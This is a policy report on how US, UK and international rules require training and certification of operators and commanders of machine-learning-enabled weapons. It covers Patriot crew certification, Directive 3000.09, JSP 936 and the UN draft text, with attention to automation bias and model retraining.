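# Training and certifying operators of machine-learning-enabled weapon systems

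## What is being trained, and what does certification mean?

A machine-learning-enabled weapon system is a weapon, with its sensors and control software, in which a learned model helps to detect, classify, track, select or engage targets. A learned model is software whose behaviour comes from example data instead of explicit rules. Its developers feed it labelled images or radar returns, often many thousands, and adjust it until its answers mostly match the labels. The US Defense Department has more than 300 AI projects in development, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The article covers a review of ten such projects by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Some of the ten pick out targets on the battlefield.

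Most of these systems still involve people in the use of force. An operator runs the weapon or only supervises it, while a commander authorises or directs its use. Armed forces train both, and they certify crews as a formal record that the training worked. The value of that record depends partly on what the person still has to do, which varies a good deal between systems.

### Three systems and the people who run them

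Patriot, the US Army's long-range air-defence missile system, follows objects in the sky by radar. Its computer sorts each of these "tracks" into a class, such as aircraft or ballistic missile. *1-62 ADA completes gunnery certification* (Lessmeister, 2015) explains that the crew works in the engagement control station, the only manned station in a Patriot fire unit. An older U.S. Army field manual, *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, is written for readers including battery commanders, tactical directors and tactical control officers. The tactical control officer is an operator who leads the crew in the station. The tactical director works at the battalion above and directs the fire of several batteries, which is a commander's job in the sense just given. The roles can overlap, because a tactical control officer with delegated authority both runs the crew and orders the shot. Patriot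 is not a clear example of a machine-learning-enabled system, because it has historically classified tracks by programmed criteria. It is still a useful comparison, because its crews supervise a machine that classifies targets for them and the Army has written openly about how it certifies those crews.

The best-known use of drones that steer by machine vision at the end of their flight is Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia. Operators chose the final target groups on their screens, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. If the radio link then dropped, the quadcopter could correct its own path, identify and rank targets with onboard computer vision, and detonate on impact. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600, a loitering munition (a drone that waits in the air for a target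 and then dives into it), left the flying to an operator until the final dive. In both cases the operator is the pilot, and the commander may be a few feet away. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, counts three to six people behind a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike: a pilot for each drone, someone watching the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to engage.

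Maven Smart System is intelligence and targeting software rather than a munition, and the Pentagon made it a formal programme of record in March 2026. Its operators are the analysts and targeting staff who check the software's proposals, and the commander is the officer who approves the strike. In *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, a Pentagon official said that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The same report describes a revision of US targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026 without public disclosure, that anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. That would change the operator's work from judging proposals to catching mistakes, which requires different training.

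### The US categories of autonomy

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by what the human operator does. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon system, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous one whose operators can halt an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Academic writers tend to describe the human as "in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" for operator-supervised ones.

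A specific target group has to be a discrete set of objects, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a model of tank. Just Security considers the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm against a tank formation, which scatters before the swarm arrives. The directive leaves unclear whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one by one, and a commander would want to have thought about this before launch.

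The category also depends on how a force operates the weapon. The manufacturer Anduril has marketed its Altius drone with an operator "on the loop", yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final call on whether to engage, which is semi-autonomous use by the US definitions. A Patriot crew can likewise make each firing decision itself or supervise while the system engages automatically. The equipment is the same either way, but a supervising crew has to notice an error and interrupt the system in time. Practice at making firing decisions may not prepare a crew to do that.

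These terms are American and may change. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. CSIS wants the new text to cover software that selects targets and commands weapons, as well as the weapons themselves. Senator Gallego (2026), writing to the defence secretary a week after the memorandum, was more worried that a rapid revision might shorten testing or limit human judgement. No replacement appears to have been published by late 2026, so the 2023 definitions remain the ones to use.

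### Certifying the weapon and certifying the people

"Certification" can refer to the machine or to the people, and the two are easy to run together.

For the machine, engineers verify the hardware and software, testers try the weapon in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts, and lawyers review whether it is consistent with the law of war. Except for certain defensive and non-lethal uses, autonomous weapons also need senior officials' approval before formal development and again before fielding. After a weapon passes its initial operational testing, the Department of Defense requires tests of any later change to make sure that critical safety features have not degraded. If a modified autonomous weapon's algorithms differ substantially from what the officials approved, it needs a new senior review.

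Qualification is an individual operator's demonstrated competence on a given system. Crew certification is a formal finding that a crew can perform its tasks together to a set standard. Currency is the recent practice that keeps a qualification or certification valid. The directive requires the military services to certify that operators have had suitable training, but it applies only to weapon systems. It is therefore debatable whether the requirement covers staff who use targeting software such as Maven, which is one practical consequence of the definition that CSIS wants to change.

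Certification of a weapon does not imply certification of its crew, or vice versa. A crew may never have seen its thoroughly tested weapon misclassify anything, and even a well-drilled crew may be using software that changed last month. A memorandum on counter-drone weapons that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed in September 2026 treats the two separately. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, it calls for legal reviews within ten days of receiving the required information and bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. The deadlines that ExecutiveGov reports all concern approvals. The memo addresses training through a general condition that delivering a system counts as success only if operators can use it lawfully and safely.

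### How a Patriot crew earns its certificate

Patriot units certify their crews through twelve "gunnery tables", which are groups of tasks of increasing difficulty. *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (2007), by Hawley and Mares of the Army Research Laboratory, describes in detail how the 5th Battalion, 7th Air Defense Artillery ran its programme. That account is nearly twenty years old, and other battalions may have done things differently.

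At each stage, soldiers had to earn a "Go" (a pass) on every task for their crew position and be able to fight an air battle of a set difficulty as part of a crew. They also needed a knowledge of tactics that broadened with each stage.

| Tables | Focus | Difficulty of the air battle | Deadline, from arrival in the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| I–IV, basic | Individual soldier | Low intensity (level 5) | 90 days |
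| V–VIII, intermediate | Forming a crew | Mid intensity (level 11) | 180 days |
| IX–XII, advanced | Developing the crew | High intensity (level 16) | 270 days |

Table VIII matters most because it qualifies a unit to deploy. Lessmeister followed a battalion through it at Fort Hood, Texas, in May 2015, at the end of several weeks in a mock deployed camp. The crews packed up the radar, launchers, antenna masts, power plant and control station ("march order"), drove in convoy to a new site, and set everything up again against the clock ("emplacement"). Soldiers in the control station then checked that every launcher showed a green light. Robertson (2014), in *4-3 ADA Conducts Certification Training*, lists site reconnaissance and safe emplacement among another battalion's Table VIII tasks. A good part of the certification therefore covers moving and assembling equipment, and crews exercise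 their judgement of the machine in the air-battle scenarios.

The evaluators at Fort Hood, including the master evaluator, belonged to the battalion being tested. The Army trains specialists for this work. RallyPoint's *Patriot Master Gunner* describes a course that teaches soldiers to develop, run and evaluate a unit's programme from Table I to Table XII. Still, a unit that scores its own crews has an incentive to pass them, and Hawley and Mares urged commanders to set up checks on the integrity of the scoring.

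None of these accounts gives a fixed interval after which Table VIII certification lapses. The Fort Hood battery was attempting it as a whole for the first time since returning from a 2014 deployment, and Robertson's battalion did it before a contingency mission, which suggests that the timing depends on the deployment cycle. Some units go on to Table XII, the top level. The U.S. Army's *Train as you Fight* reports on the first battery in the Pacific to complete a collective Table XII certification while manning the system. In the battalion that Hawley and Mares describe, crews that had reached Table XII then did refresher training, professional reading and tactical seminars for as long as the soldiers stayed in the unit.

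Hawley and Mares's interviewees called Table VIII a "learners permit". A crew at that level could handle straightforward situations but might struggle with ambiguous ones. Writing after Patriot units had shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, Hawley and Mares therefore warned commanders not to equate certification with being fully qualified. By their account, Israel required at least 31 months of training and unit experience before full certification as a tactical control officer, compared with 270 days for all twelve tables in the American battalion. They also cite a rule of thumb that entry-level expertise takes 5,000 hours of practice, but the Israeli comparison seems to be better evidence. Training scenarios also lose their value after about three uses with the same trainees, who recognise them and start to game them, so a "Go" on a familiar scenario may show memory more than judgement.

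### What a learned model adds

Hawley and Mares wanted Patriot crews to treat automation as usually, but not always, correct. Operators had to supervise unreliable machines before weapons used learned models, but these models make that skill harder to teach.

An instructor can explain a programmed rule. Suppose the software labels anything above a certain speed on a steep downward path as a ballistic missile. The instructor can state that rule, describe an aircraft it would mislabel, and build an exercise around that aircraft. A learned model's behaviour depends on a large set of numbers adjusted during training rather than on a rule someone wrote, and its developers find out what it does mostly by testing it. A manual can therefore give the model's accuracy on particular test data, but not a complete list of the conditions in which it will be wrong.

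The crew gets an error rate for the model. If a model classifies 95 in 100 vehicles correctly in tests and its errors are independent, an operator who accepts 20 of its classifications has about a 64 per cent chance of accepting at least one mistake. The error rate doesn't show which classifications are wrong. The display may show a confidence percentage for each output, but interpreting it properly is a separate skill. In practice, errors tend to cluster in the kinds of cases that the training data lacked.

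Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. A model that learned to recognise tanks from summer photographs may do badly in snow, or when the enemy changes its camouflage. The 95 per cent figure was fair for summer, but the operator has no direct way to see that it no longer holds. Before officials approve the fielding of an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, the Department of Defense requires a system for monitoring changes in environment, data inputs and use that could contribute to failures. Practice may lag behind this requirement. KJZZ reports that three of the ten officials in the GAO's survey did not know whether their projects would have continuous monitoring after deployment, though the sample was small and some projects were at an early stage. Without such monitoring, the crew has to detect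 the shift itself.

The usual remedy for distribution shift is to retrain the model on newer data, and US policy provides for this by requiring testers to confirm that a weapon's autonomy algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". Each retraining produces a new version, meaning a particular release of the model and its surrounding software. After an ordinary software update, the developer can tell the crew which rule changed, but this isn't possible after retraining. A retrained model can be better on average but worse on some inputs. If the old version got 50 test images in 1,000 wrong and the new one gets 30 wrong, ten of those 30 may be images that the old version got right. The symbols and menus can stay the same, so an operator's sense of when to distrust the machine can go out of date without any visible sign.

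The deadlines in the battalion's gunnery programme were counted from the day a soldier arrived, so a software release on day 200 would not have changed them. For a major new Patriot build in 2005 and 2006, the Army ran separate training on the new equipment. Hawley and Mares watched the test unit complete the training events without meeting its individual and crew performance objectives.

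## What does United States policy require operators to be taught?

The Patriot battalion's deadlines and pass marks applied to one weapon and one branch of the Army. The Pentagon-wide policy is Directive 3000.09, which covers training in a handful of sentences. It requires the military services to certify that operators have been trained in what their weapon can do, in doctrine and in tactics. The services must also teach both operators and commanders how the weapon's autonomy works and what its limits are. The directive sets no syllabus, hours or pass mark, and it doesn't specify which software changes should require a crew to retrain.

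The Department of Defense's January 2023 text still appears to be in force. The presidential memorandum required an update by 3 September, but the Pentagon did not appear to have published one by 4 December.

### Which weapons the training duties cover

The duties apply to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, and manually guided munitions, among other things.

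The directive excludes manually guided munitions, which arguably include a small attack drone that a pilot steers all the way into its target. In that case, the directive does not require anyone to certify the pilot's training. If the manufacturer then adds a learned model that locks on to the chosen target and flies the last few hundred metres, the drone becomes a semi-autonomous weapon and the duty to certify applies.

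### Training as part of the case for the weapon

Paragraph 1.2.a(1) lists the measures that should make the department confident in a weapon. They include verification and testing of the machine, as well as training, doctrine and tactics "applicable to the system in question". Together these measures must "provide sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against an adversary who adapts, keep to the time and area its commander intended, and be robust enough to limit failures. A weapon with excellent test results but no training programme therefore does not meet the requirement. A general course on artificial intelligence would not meet it either, on a natural reading, because the training has to fit the particular system.

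Paragraph 1.2.a(3) requires the display and controls to be readily understandable "to trained operators", for example by showing which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. They must also give feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Designers are responsible for meeting these requirements, but they only have to make the display clear to people who have already been trained. If a display confuses the soldiers who try it, the developer might satisfy the paragraph either by redesigning the display or by lengthening the course. The directive doesn't limit how much training designers may assume operators have had.

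Two other provisions concern understanding of the technology. Paragraph 1.2.a(2) requires a weapon's technologies and data sources to be transparent to, auditable by and explainable by "relevant personnel". Paragraph 1.2.f requires weapons that use AI to comply with the department's AI ethical principles, one of which is that relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how developers built it and how to operate it. Operators are obvious candidates for "relevant personnel", but the directive doesn't define the phrase, so a service could argue that it is enough for its engineers to understand the technology.

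The department also has few people to decide what an appropriate understanding would be. KJZZ reports that the Pentagon division that helps manage responsible-AI education had authority to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three of the posts by February 2026. Four of the ten project officials the GAO surveyed said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI guidelines. Those officials build systems rather than operate them, so their answers are only indirect evidence about what crews learn.

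### Who has to train and certify whom

The second part of the directive assigns duties by office. Under paragraph 2.4, the Under Secretary of Defense for Personnel and Readiness sets policy for training individuals and for training units and staffs collectively. This distinction roughly matches the one between qualification and crew certification. The paragraph refers to the department's general directive on military training and adds nothing specific to autonomy.

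Paragraph 2.9 requires the military services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies to develop training while they develop the weapon. The services do most of this work. Two clauses near the end of the paragraph's long list state what people have to learn.

Under 2.9.b(7), the services must certify that operators "have been trained in system capabilities, doctrine, and TTPs" (tactics, techniques and procedures). The training must enable operators to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force and to use the weapon with appropriate care under the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement.

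Under 2.9.b(8), the services must establish and periodically review training so that operators and commanders understand the "functioning, capabilities, and limitations of a system's autonomy" in realistic conditions, including when an adversary interferes.

The duty to certify is narrower than the duty to teach. It covers only operators, so an officer who authorises a strike without operating the weapon needs no certificate under this directive. It also mentions capabilities but not limitations. A service could comply with the wording of 2.9.b(7) by certifying that a crew has learned what a target-recognition model does, without certifying that the crew has completed the training on where the model fails. That would be a poor reading of the clause, because its stated purpose is sound judgement and an operator can hardly judge well without knowing the system's limits.

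It is also unclear whether operators must pass an assessment. "Have been trained" means that they have taken a course, which doesn't by itself demonstrate competence. One could argue that a service can't honestly certify that training enables good judgement without testing the trainees, but the directive leaves the decision on testing to the services. It also sets no expiry date for the certificate, so it has no rule on keeping training current.

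Paragraph 2.10 requires the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to develop and implement joint training (training for operations that involve several services). Paragraph 2.12 requires the combatant commanders, the senior officers who run US operations in a region or a field such as special operations, to use these weapons in ways consistent with the weapons' design, testing and certification, and with "operator training".

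This last requirement means that training limits how a commander may use a weapon. For example, an air-defence system might be able either to wait for a crew's approval or to fire by itself under supervision. If its crews have practised only the approval mode and a combatant commander facing a mass drone attack orders automatic fire, the order seems inconsistent with their training, even if the Pentagon has approved both modes. Paragraph 2.12 doesn't assign anyone to check for this, so in practice the combatant commander's own staff would have to notice.

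The directive mentions "curricula" only in paragraph 2.3.f. That paragraph requires the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering to maintain certification processes and curricula for the personnel who test and verify autonomous weapons, not for those who operate them. Each service decides for itself what its operators study.

### What senior officials check before fielding

Section 4 sets the criteria for the two senior reviews of autonomous weapons. The review before formal development covers seven criteria, none of which mentions training. Training enters at the review before fielding, when the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs must verify three things that bear on it:

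- The system's capabilities, interface, doctrine, tactics and training "have been demonstrated" to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate judgement and take appropriate care.
- Adequate training is available, the responsible organisations review it periodically, and operators and commanders use it to understand the functioning, capabilities and limitations of the autonomy.
- Trained operators can readily understand the design and interface.

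These criteria are stronger than the duties in paragraph 2.9. "Demonstrated" implies that someone must produce evidence, most plausibly from trials in which ordinary crews use the weapon, though the directive doesn't define what counts. The second criterion also requires that people use the training, so a course that exists only on paper wouldn't meet it.

Many weapons are exempt from this review, including all those that work only in semi-autonomous modes. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or deployed uncrewed vehicles are also exempt if they engage objects, not people. So are jammers and other non-lethal, non-kinetic systems used against equipment. A loitering munition with machine vision whose operator picks each target would be exempt as a semi-autonomous weapon. The service that fields such a weapon also designs the training and certifies the operators,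 and the directive doesn't require a senior official outside the service to verify the result. This resembles, on a much larger scale, the Patriot battalion whose own evaluators scored its crews.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver covers the requirements of Section 4 and paragraph 1.2.c, but not the duties in paragraph 2.9. A service that fielded an autonomous weapon under a waiver would therefore still have to certify its operators, but it would not have to demonstrate that the training works.

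### When a modified weapon needs new approval

Paragraph 1.2.c(2) lists five respects in which a substantial difference can send an approved weapon back for both senior reviews:

- its algorithms
- its intended missions
- the environments in which the force intends to use it
- its intended targets
- the countermeasures expected from an adversary

The difference must also take the weapon outside the scope of the earlier approval.

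Suppose officials have approved a drone that finds and attacks tanks on its own in open country. Training it to attack lorries as well would change the target set, and using it in a city would change the environment. Either change would probably require a new review. It is less clear whether retraining the model on more pictures of the same tanks would require one, because this changes the numbers inside the algorithm but not the weapon's purpose, and may hardly change its test scores. The directive doesn't specify how to measure "substantially", whether by comparing the model's structure, its average accuracy or the individual images on which the old and new versions disagree. The department's Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only if a service asks.

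This rule matters for crews because a new fielding review includes the training criteria. No other part of the directive can require senior officials to re-examine what operators and commanders know because of a software change. The rule applies only to autonomous weapons that needed review in the first place, so a semi-autonomous weapon can be updated any number of times without a new review, provided that it stays semi-autonomous.

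Smaller changes require only tests of the machine. Under Section 3, testers must check the safety features and identify new operating states, the directive's term for the different conditions a system can be in. No matching clause requires the services to tell operators what the testers found or to train them on it. A service could reasonably read its duty of periodic review to cover this, but "periodically" could mean every release or every five years.

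### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The Department of Defense's original directive, issued in November 2012, already required operators to be certified and training to be reviewed. Its wording on certification was nearly the same as the current directive's. A 2017 revision updated titles and references but left the training clauses unchanged. The 2023 text made larger changes around those clauses.

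| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of testing and training | To "ensure" that the weapon functions as anticipated | To "provide sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Scope of training | The department must establish it | It must also apply to the particular system |
| Display | Understandable to trained operators | Also, for example, shows which actions fall to the operator and which to the system |
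| Certifying operators | Covers training for applicable rules of engagement | Adds rules that the services can reasonably expect to apply |
| Joint training | No duty on the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | The Chairman develops and implements it |
| Certifying testers | No provision | An under secretary maintains certification processes and curricula |
| Modified weapons | No separate rule for variants of approved weapons | New senior review after a substantial change outside the earlier approval |

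"Provide sufficient confidence" is a weaker legal standard than "ensure", the wording it replaced. But the older standard was hard to satisfy literally, because no amount of testing can guarantee how a weapon will behave in every battle, especially one that relies on a learned model. The new wording allows for the failures that will remain after testing. This makes operator training more important, because the crew may be the last chance to catch those failures. The directive gives no figure for how much confidence is sufficient, so somebody has to decide.

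The clause on reviewing training still uses the word "ensure", in the phrase "ensure operators and commanders understand" the system. On paper, the department therefore holds its training to a firmer standard than its machines. Ensuring that a person understands a system's limitations is not obviously easier than ensuring that the system works, and without a test of understanding, it is hard to see how a service would know it had succeeded.

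### What the directive leaves open

The directive doesn't list topics for a training course. The closest it comes is the glossary's definition of "failure", whose listed causes include human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, lost communications, coding errors, cyber-attacks, jamming, spoofing, decoys and unanticipated situations. An instructor could build an exercise around each cause, though the directive doesn't require it. The list omits several problems that matter for learned models in particular, such as a confidence score that is too high or a new version that fails on cases the old one handled.

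The officer would also have to decide how many hours the course should take, what the passing mark is, whether a crew has to pass together, who signs the certificate and how long it lasts. Two services could make very different decisions for the same drone and both comply.

One argument for leaving these details out is that the directive covers everything from missile-defence batteries to small drones, and no single number of training hours could suit them all. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official assigned to update the directive in 2022, told NOTUS in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that its drafters meant it to adapt to new technology. Senator Mike Rounds warned in the same article that a policy on AI may be out of date within six months. A syllabus written in January 2023 would probably be outdated by now.

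That argument works well for the syllabus but less well for other requirements. The Pentagon could require a competence test, an expiry date for certification and a decision on retraining with each new version of a system, since none of these would depend on the technology of a particular year. The services could then fill in the details for each weapon.

Service regulations and training standards for individual weapons sit below the directive, and the department does not publish all of them. Gaps in the directive therefore show the limits of what the Pentagon requires of every service, not whether crews are trained.

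### The orders of June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, directs the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It replaced an earlier memorandum and, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, revokes certain Biden administration restrictions. Two of the new memorandum's provisions concern training.

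Section 3(a) orders the update of Directive 3000.09 and the yearly reviews. Its stated purpose is the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command. It doesn't mention operator training, and it neither protects nor removes the duty to certify. The update must be consistent with the memorandum's general policy, which requires AI systems to be controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. For a weapon under human supervision, that ability depends partly on the supervisor's skill, so the drafters would have good reason to keep the training clauses and perhaps strengthen them.

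Yearly review would be much more frequent than before, since the department took ten years to replace the 2012 text. Section 3(e) also requires agencies to bring all their relevant policies into line and review them annually. If these include training policy, the rules for certifying crews could in principle change every year. Some of the new rules may be secret, because the memorandum calls for a classified annex.

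Section 5(c) ordered an "AI for National Security Curriculum" within 120 days, by 3 October. The defence secretary and the Director of National Intelligence share responsibility for it. The curriculum should train "relevant personnel" to use AI systems in line with applicable guidance and to stay literate about the current state of AI, including its capabilities and limitations. The explicit mention of limitations improves on the directive's certification clause, and staying literate implies more than a single course.

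The curriculum has to serve intelligence analysts as well as soldiers, and the memorandum requires no test or certificate. A lesson on why image classifiers fail in unfamiliar conditions would help a drone operator ask better questions, but the operator would not learn from it which conditions make the model in their own drone fail. Section 5(c) does not require the agencies to publish the curriculum, so outsiders may be unable to judge how close it comes to teaching that.

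### The revised targeting doctrine

Operators' certified training must cover doctrine, so a change in doctrine can change what they have to learn even if the directive stays the same. The joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how US forces choose what to strike, is unclassified, but the latest public edition dates from 2018. Outsiders' knowledge of the April 2026 revision comes from Bloomberg.

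The doctrine has a new chapter on systems in which AI initiates actions. It also tells forces to "exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and an appendix adds that automation does not replace human thinking. Both warnings address automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or to miss what it fails to flag. They are a start but give an instructor little to work with, and Bloomberg's account mentions no exercise or standard by which a targeting team could show that it avoids over-reliance.

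The doctrine also makes commanders responsible for obeying the law of war, and for priorities, effects and timing whatever automated tool they use. The 2023 directive provides for training commanders in a system's limitations but doesn't require anyone to certify that they have received it. The officer most responsible for a strike may therefore have less formal proof of understanding the software than others involved.

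Directive 3000.09's definition of an autonomous weapon system does not support a defence official's claim to NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the department uses autonomous capabilities. A course based on that claim would teach operators to approve shots but not to interrupt a weapon they only supervise.

### Proposals in Congress

The Senate's version of the annual defence authorization bill would put parts of this policy into law. According to NOTUS, it would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from the directive. Neither the bill nor the directive spells out what that judgement would look like. The bill would also write into law some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons, and require the department to report incidents with such weapons to Congress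 and share details of its safety testing. None of the provisions that NOTUS describes deals with operator training. However, instructors need real failures to build exercises around, so the incident reports could help them if the department passed the reports on to the schools.

Section 917 of the bill might affect operators more directly. It would authorise a new command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own career fields, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. An operator in a dedicated career field could spend years on such weapons, as the Israeli Patriot programme required its officers to do, instead of learning one between other postings. The House had not adopted the provision. As of 17 November, according to the Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), Congress still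 had to negotiate and pass a final bill, with little time left before control of both chambers changed hands.

The Pentagon has begun to act on career fields without waiting for the bill. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on a 30 November memorandum from the officials setting up a similar command. The memorandum set 4 December as the date for directing the services on career fields and ratings (the Navy's word for enlisted specialities) in robotics. The new command should reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027.

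## What do allied and international policies require?

The nearest British counterpart to Directive 3000.09 is Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It regulates AI rather than weapons, so it covers software that recognises objects in surveillance images and tools that help staff choose a course of action. The policy clearly applies to a British analyst using something like Maven, but it is less certain that the American directive would apply to an analyst doing the same work.

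### What British users have to learn

In JSP 936, "users" includes both the people who operate a system and those who decide whether to employ it. Training should help them understand how the system behaves, how well it performs, where its limits are, and how far to trust it in different conditions. The UK Ministry of Defence considers it essential that training include edge cases, meaning unusual situations at the limits of what the system can handle, which push the crew into "reversionary ways of working". For example, a drone operator might practise noticing when a target-recognition model fails in smoke and going back to steering by hand. The US directive calls for training in realistic conditions but doesn't require practice at falling back to manual methods.

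The publication is less clear about how much of this is compulsory. It reserves "must" for requirements and "should" for recommended good practice, and its sentence on edge cases uses neither. A separate paragraph recommends considering limitations and trust when analysing users' training needs. The compulsory clause is more general. It requires staff to have appropriate training and supervision until they are sufficiently competent. That is still a better standard than the American "have been trained", because training has to continue until staff can do the job.

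When the UK Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, it had not set competency profiles for any AI-specific role. It noted that most of these roles already existed and might need reassessment. For instance, an air-defence operator presumably already has to meet a standard for using the radar and missiles, and that standard may need rewriting once a machine-learning model starts to classify the radar tracks.

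A project that can't comply with one of the publication's requirements may adapt it after assessing the risk. The cover note describes the publication as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state".

JSP 936, unlike the American directive, raises the possibility of training a crew and a model together so that each learns from the other's behaviour. The ministry would then require separate assurance for each team. This would complicate crew certification, since a certificate earned with a model adapted to the crew's habits might mean little after a new operator joined or the crew moved to another copy of the software.

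### Who signs for British training

The ministry's main budget-holding organisations are responsible for training. In each one, a nominated person must ensure that all staff working with AI are suitably qualified and experienced, and must consult the organisation's Responsible AI Senior Officer, who oversees assurance for its AI projects. Each year the organisation's executive board must send a Statement of AI Ethical Assurance, with auditable evidence, to the Second Permanent Under Secretary, a senior ministry official.

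The American certificate covers a weapon's operators, whereas the British statement covers a whole organisation. JSP 936 doesn't list training records among the evidence for the statement, so a board could send an accurate one even if one of its crews was badly prepared. The yearly deadline still gives someone senior a regular reason to ask about training.

### What happens after a British software update

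When developers update a model, for example by retraining it on new data, testers must check its old behaviour as well as the new. JSP 936 mentions "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses earlier abilities as it learns new ones. It also requires developers to involve users in testing after retraining, so at least some operators will have seen how the new version behaves before the rest of the force receives it.

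No clause requires further training for crews that took no part in testing a retrained model. Suppose a retrained detector recognises more kinds of vehicle but is worse at finding lorries under camouflage netting. Developers must supply information on the model's known errors and weaknesses, and the risk owner must have access to it before anyone reuses the model. Operators must be told the operating context for which the system is designed, but an accurate description of that context might not mention netting. A crew that took no part in the tests could therefore go on trusting the detector to find lorries under netting.

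Unpublished rules may cover retraining crews after each release. *Supporting Resources*, a page for a military-ethics tool developed with the defence laboratory Dstl, notes that Part 2 of JSP 936 is not publicly available. In the published Part 1, the UK Ministry of Defence replaced references to its other internal rules with "extant internal policy". Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a particular regiment retrains its crews after each release.

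### NATO and weapons from allies

NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI when the ministry published JSP 936. The ministry describes it as a way for allies to trust each other's technology, so the standard seems likely to certify AI systems or the processes behind them rather than crews. The ministry says its own ethical principles align closely with NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI.

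If British forces buy a model from an ally, their Responsible AI Senior Officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy. But the manufacturer may issue new versions on its own schedule, and British instructors may not learn what changed. JSP 936 recommends considering contract terms that give access to data and algorithms throughout a system's life. Such access would help instructors find out what changed.

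### The Political Declaration of 2023

The United States unveiled its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in The Hague in February 2023. The Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) reports that 32 states had endorsed it by 1 November of that year. A later State Department count, published by the US Air Force's 315th Airlift Wing, put the number at 47.

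Endorsers of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* accept that military AI must comply with international law and operate within a responsible human chain of command. The declaration also urges them to train their staff, according to its summary in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. It covers decision-support software as well as weapons, which makes it broader than Directive 3000.09. The declaration is a public promise and isn't legally binding, so an endorser that fails to train its staff doesn't break any law.

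### The training clauses in the UN draft

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, with a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) doing the detailed work. The group's 2023 report called for adequate training of human operators, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. From 2024 the group worked on a single evolving draft. The 18 December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contains two clauses on training.

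Under the draft's first clause, states should ensure "appropriate guidance, training and instructions" for operators and the responsible chain of command, so that they understand what the weapon can and can't do in its expected use and what effects to anticipate. Under the second, states should train personnel to understand their instructions and the capabilities and limitations of the weapon's autonomous functions. States should also prevent and mitigate automation bias as much as possible, though the draft doesn't specify training as the method.

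Under another clause, states should review a weapon for compliance with the law of war if a modification significantly changes how it identifies, selects or engages targets, or its anticipated effects. Lawyers carry out this review, which doesn't cover the crew's training.

| | US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | UK JSP 936 (2024) | UN draft (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Most defence AI, including decision-support software | Lethal autonomous weapons |
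| People covered | Operators and commanders | All staff working with AI, including those who decide on its use | Operators and the responsible chain of command |
| What they need to understand | How the autonomy works, its capabilities and its limitations | Behaviour, performance, limitations and how far to trust the system | Capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects |
| Certification of people | The service certifies operators | No certificate for individuals or crews in Part 1; yearly statement by each organisation | None |
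| Retraining after an update | No explicit rule | No explicit rule, but users take part in testing | No explicit rule; legal review of significant changes |
| Binding? | Yes, within the US Defense Department | Yes, within the UK ministry, with room for exceptions | No |

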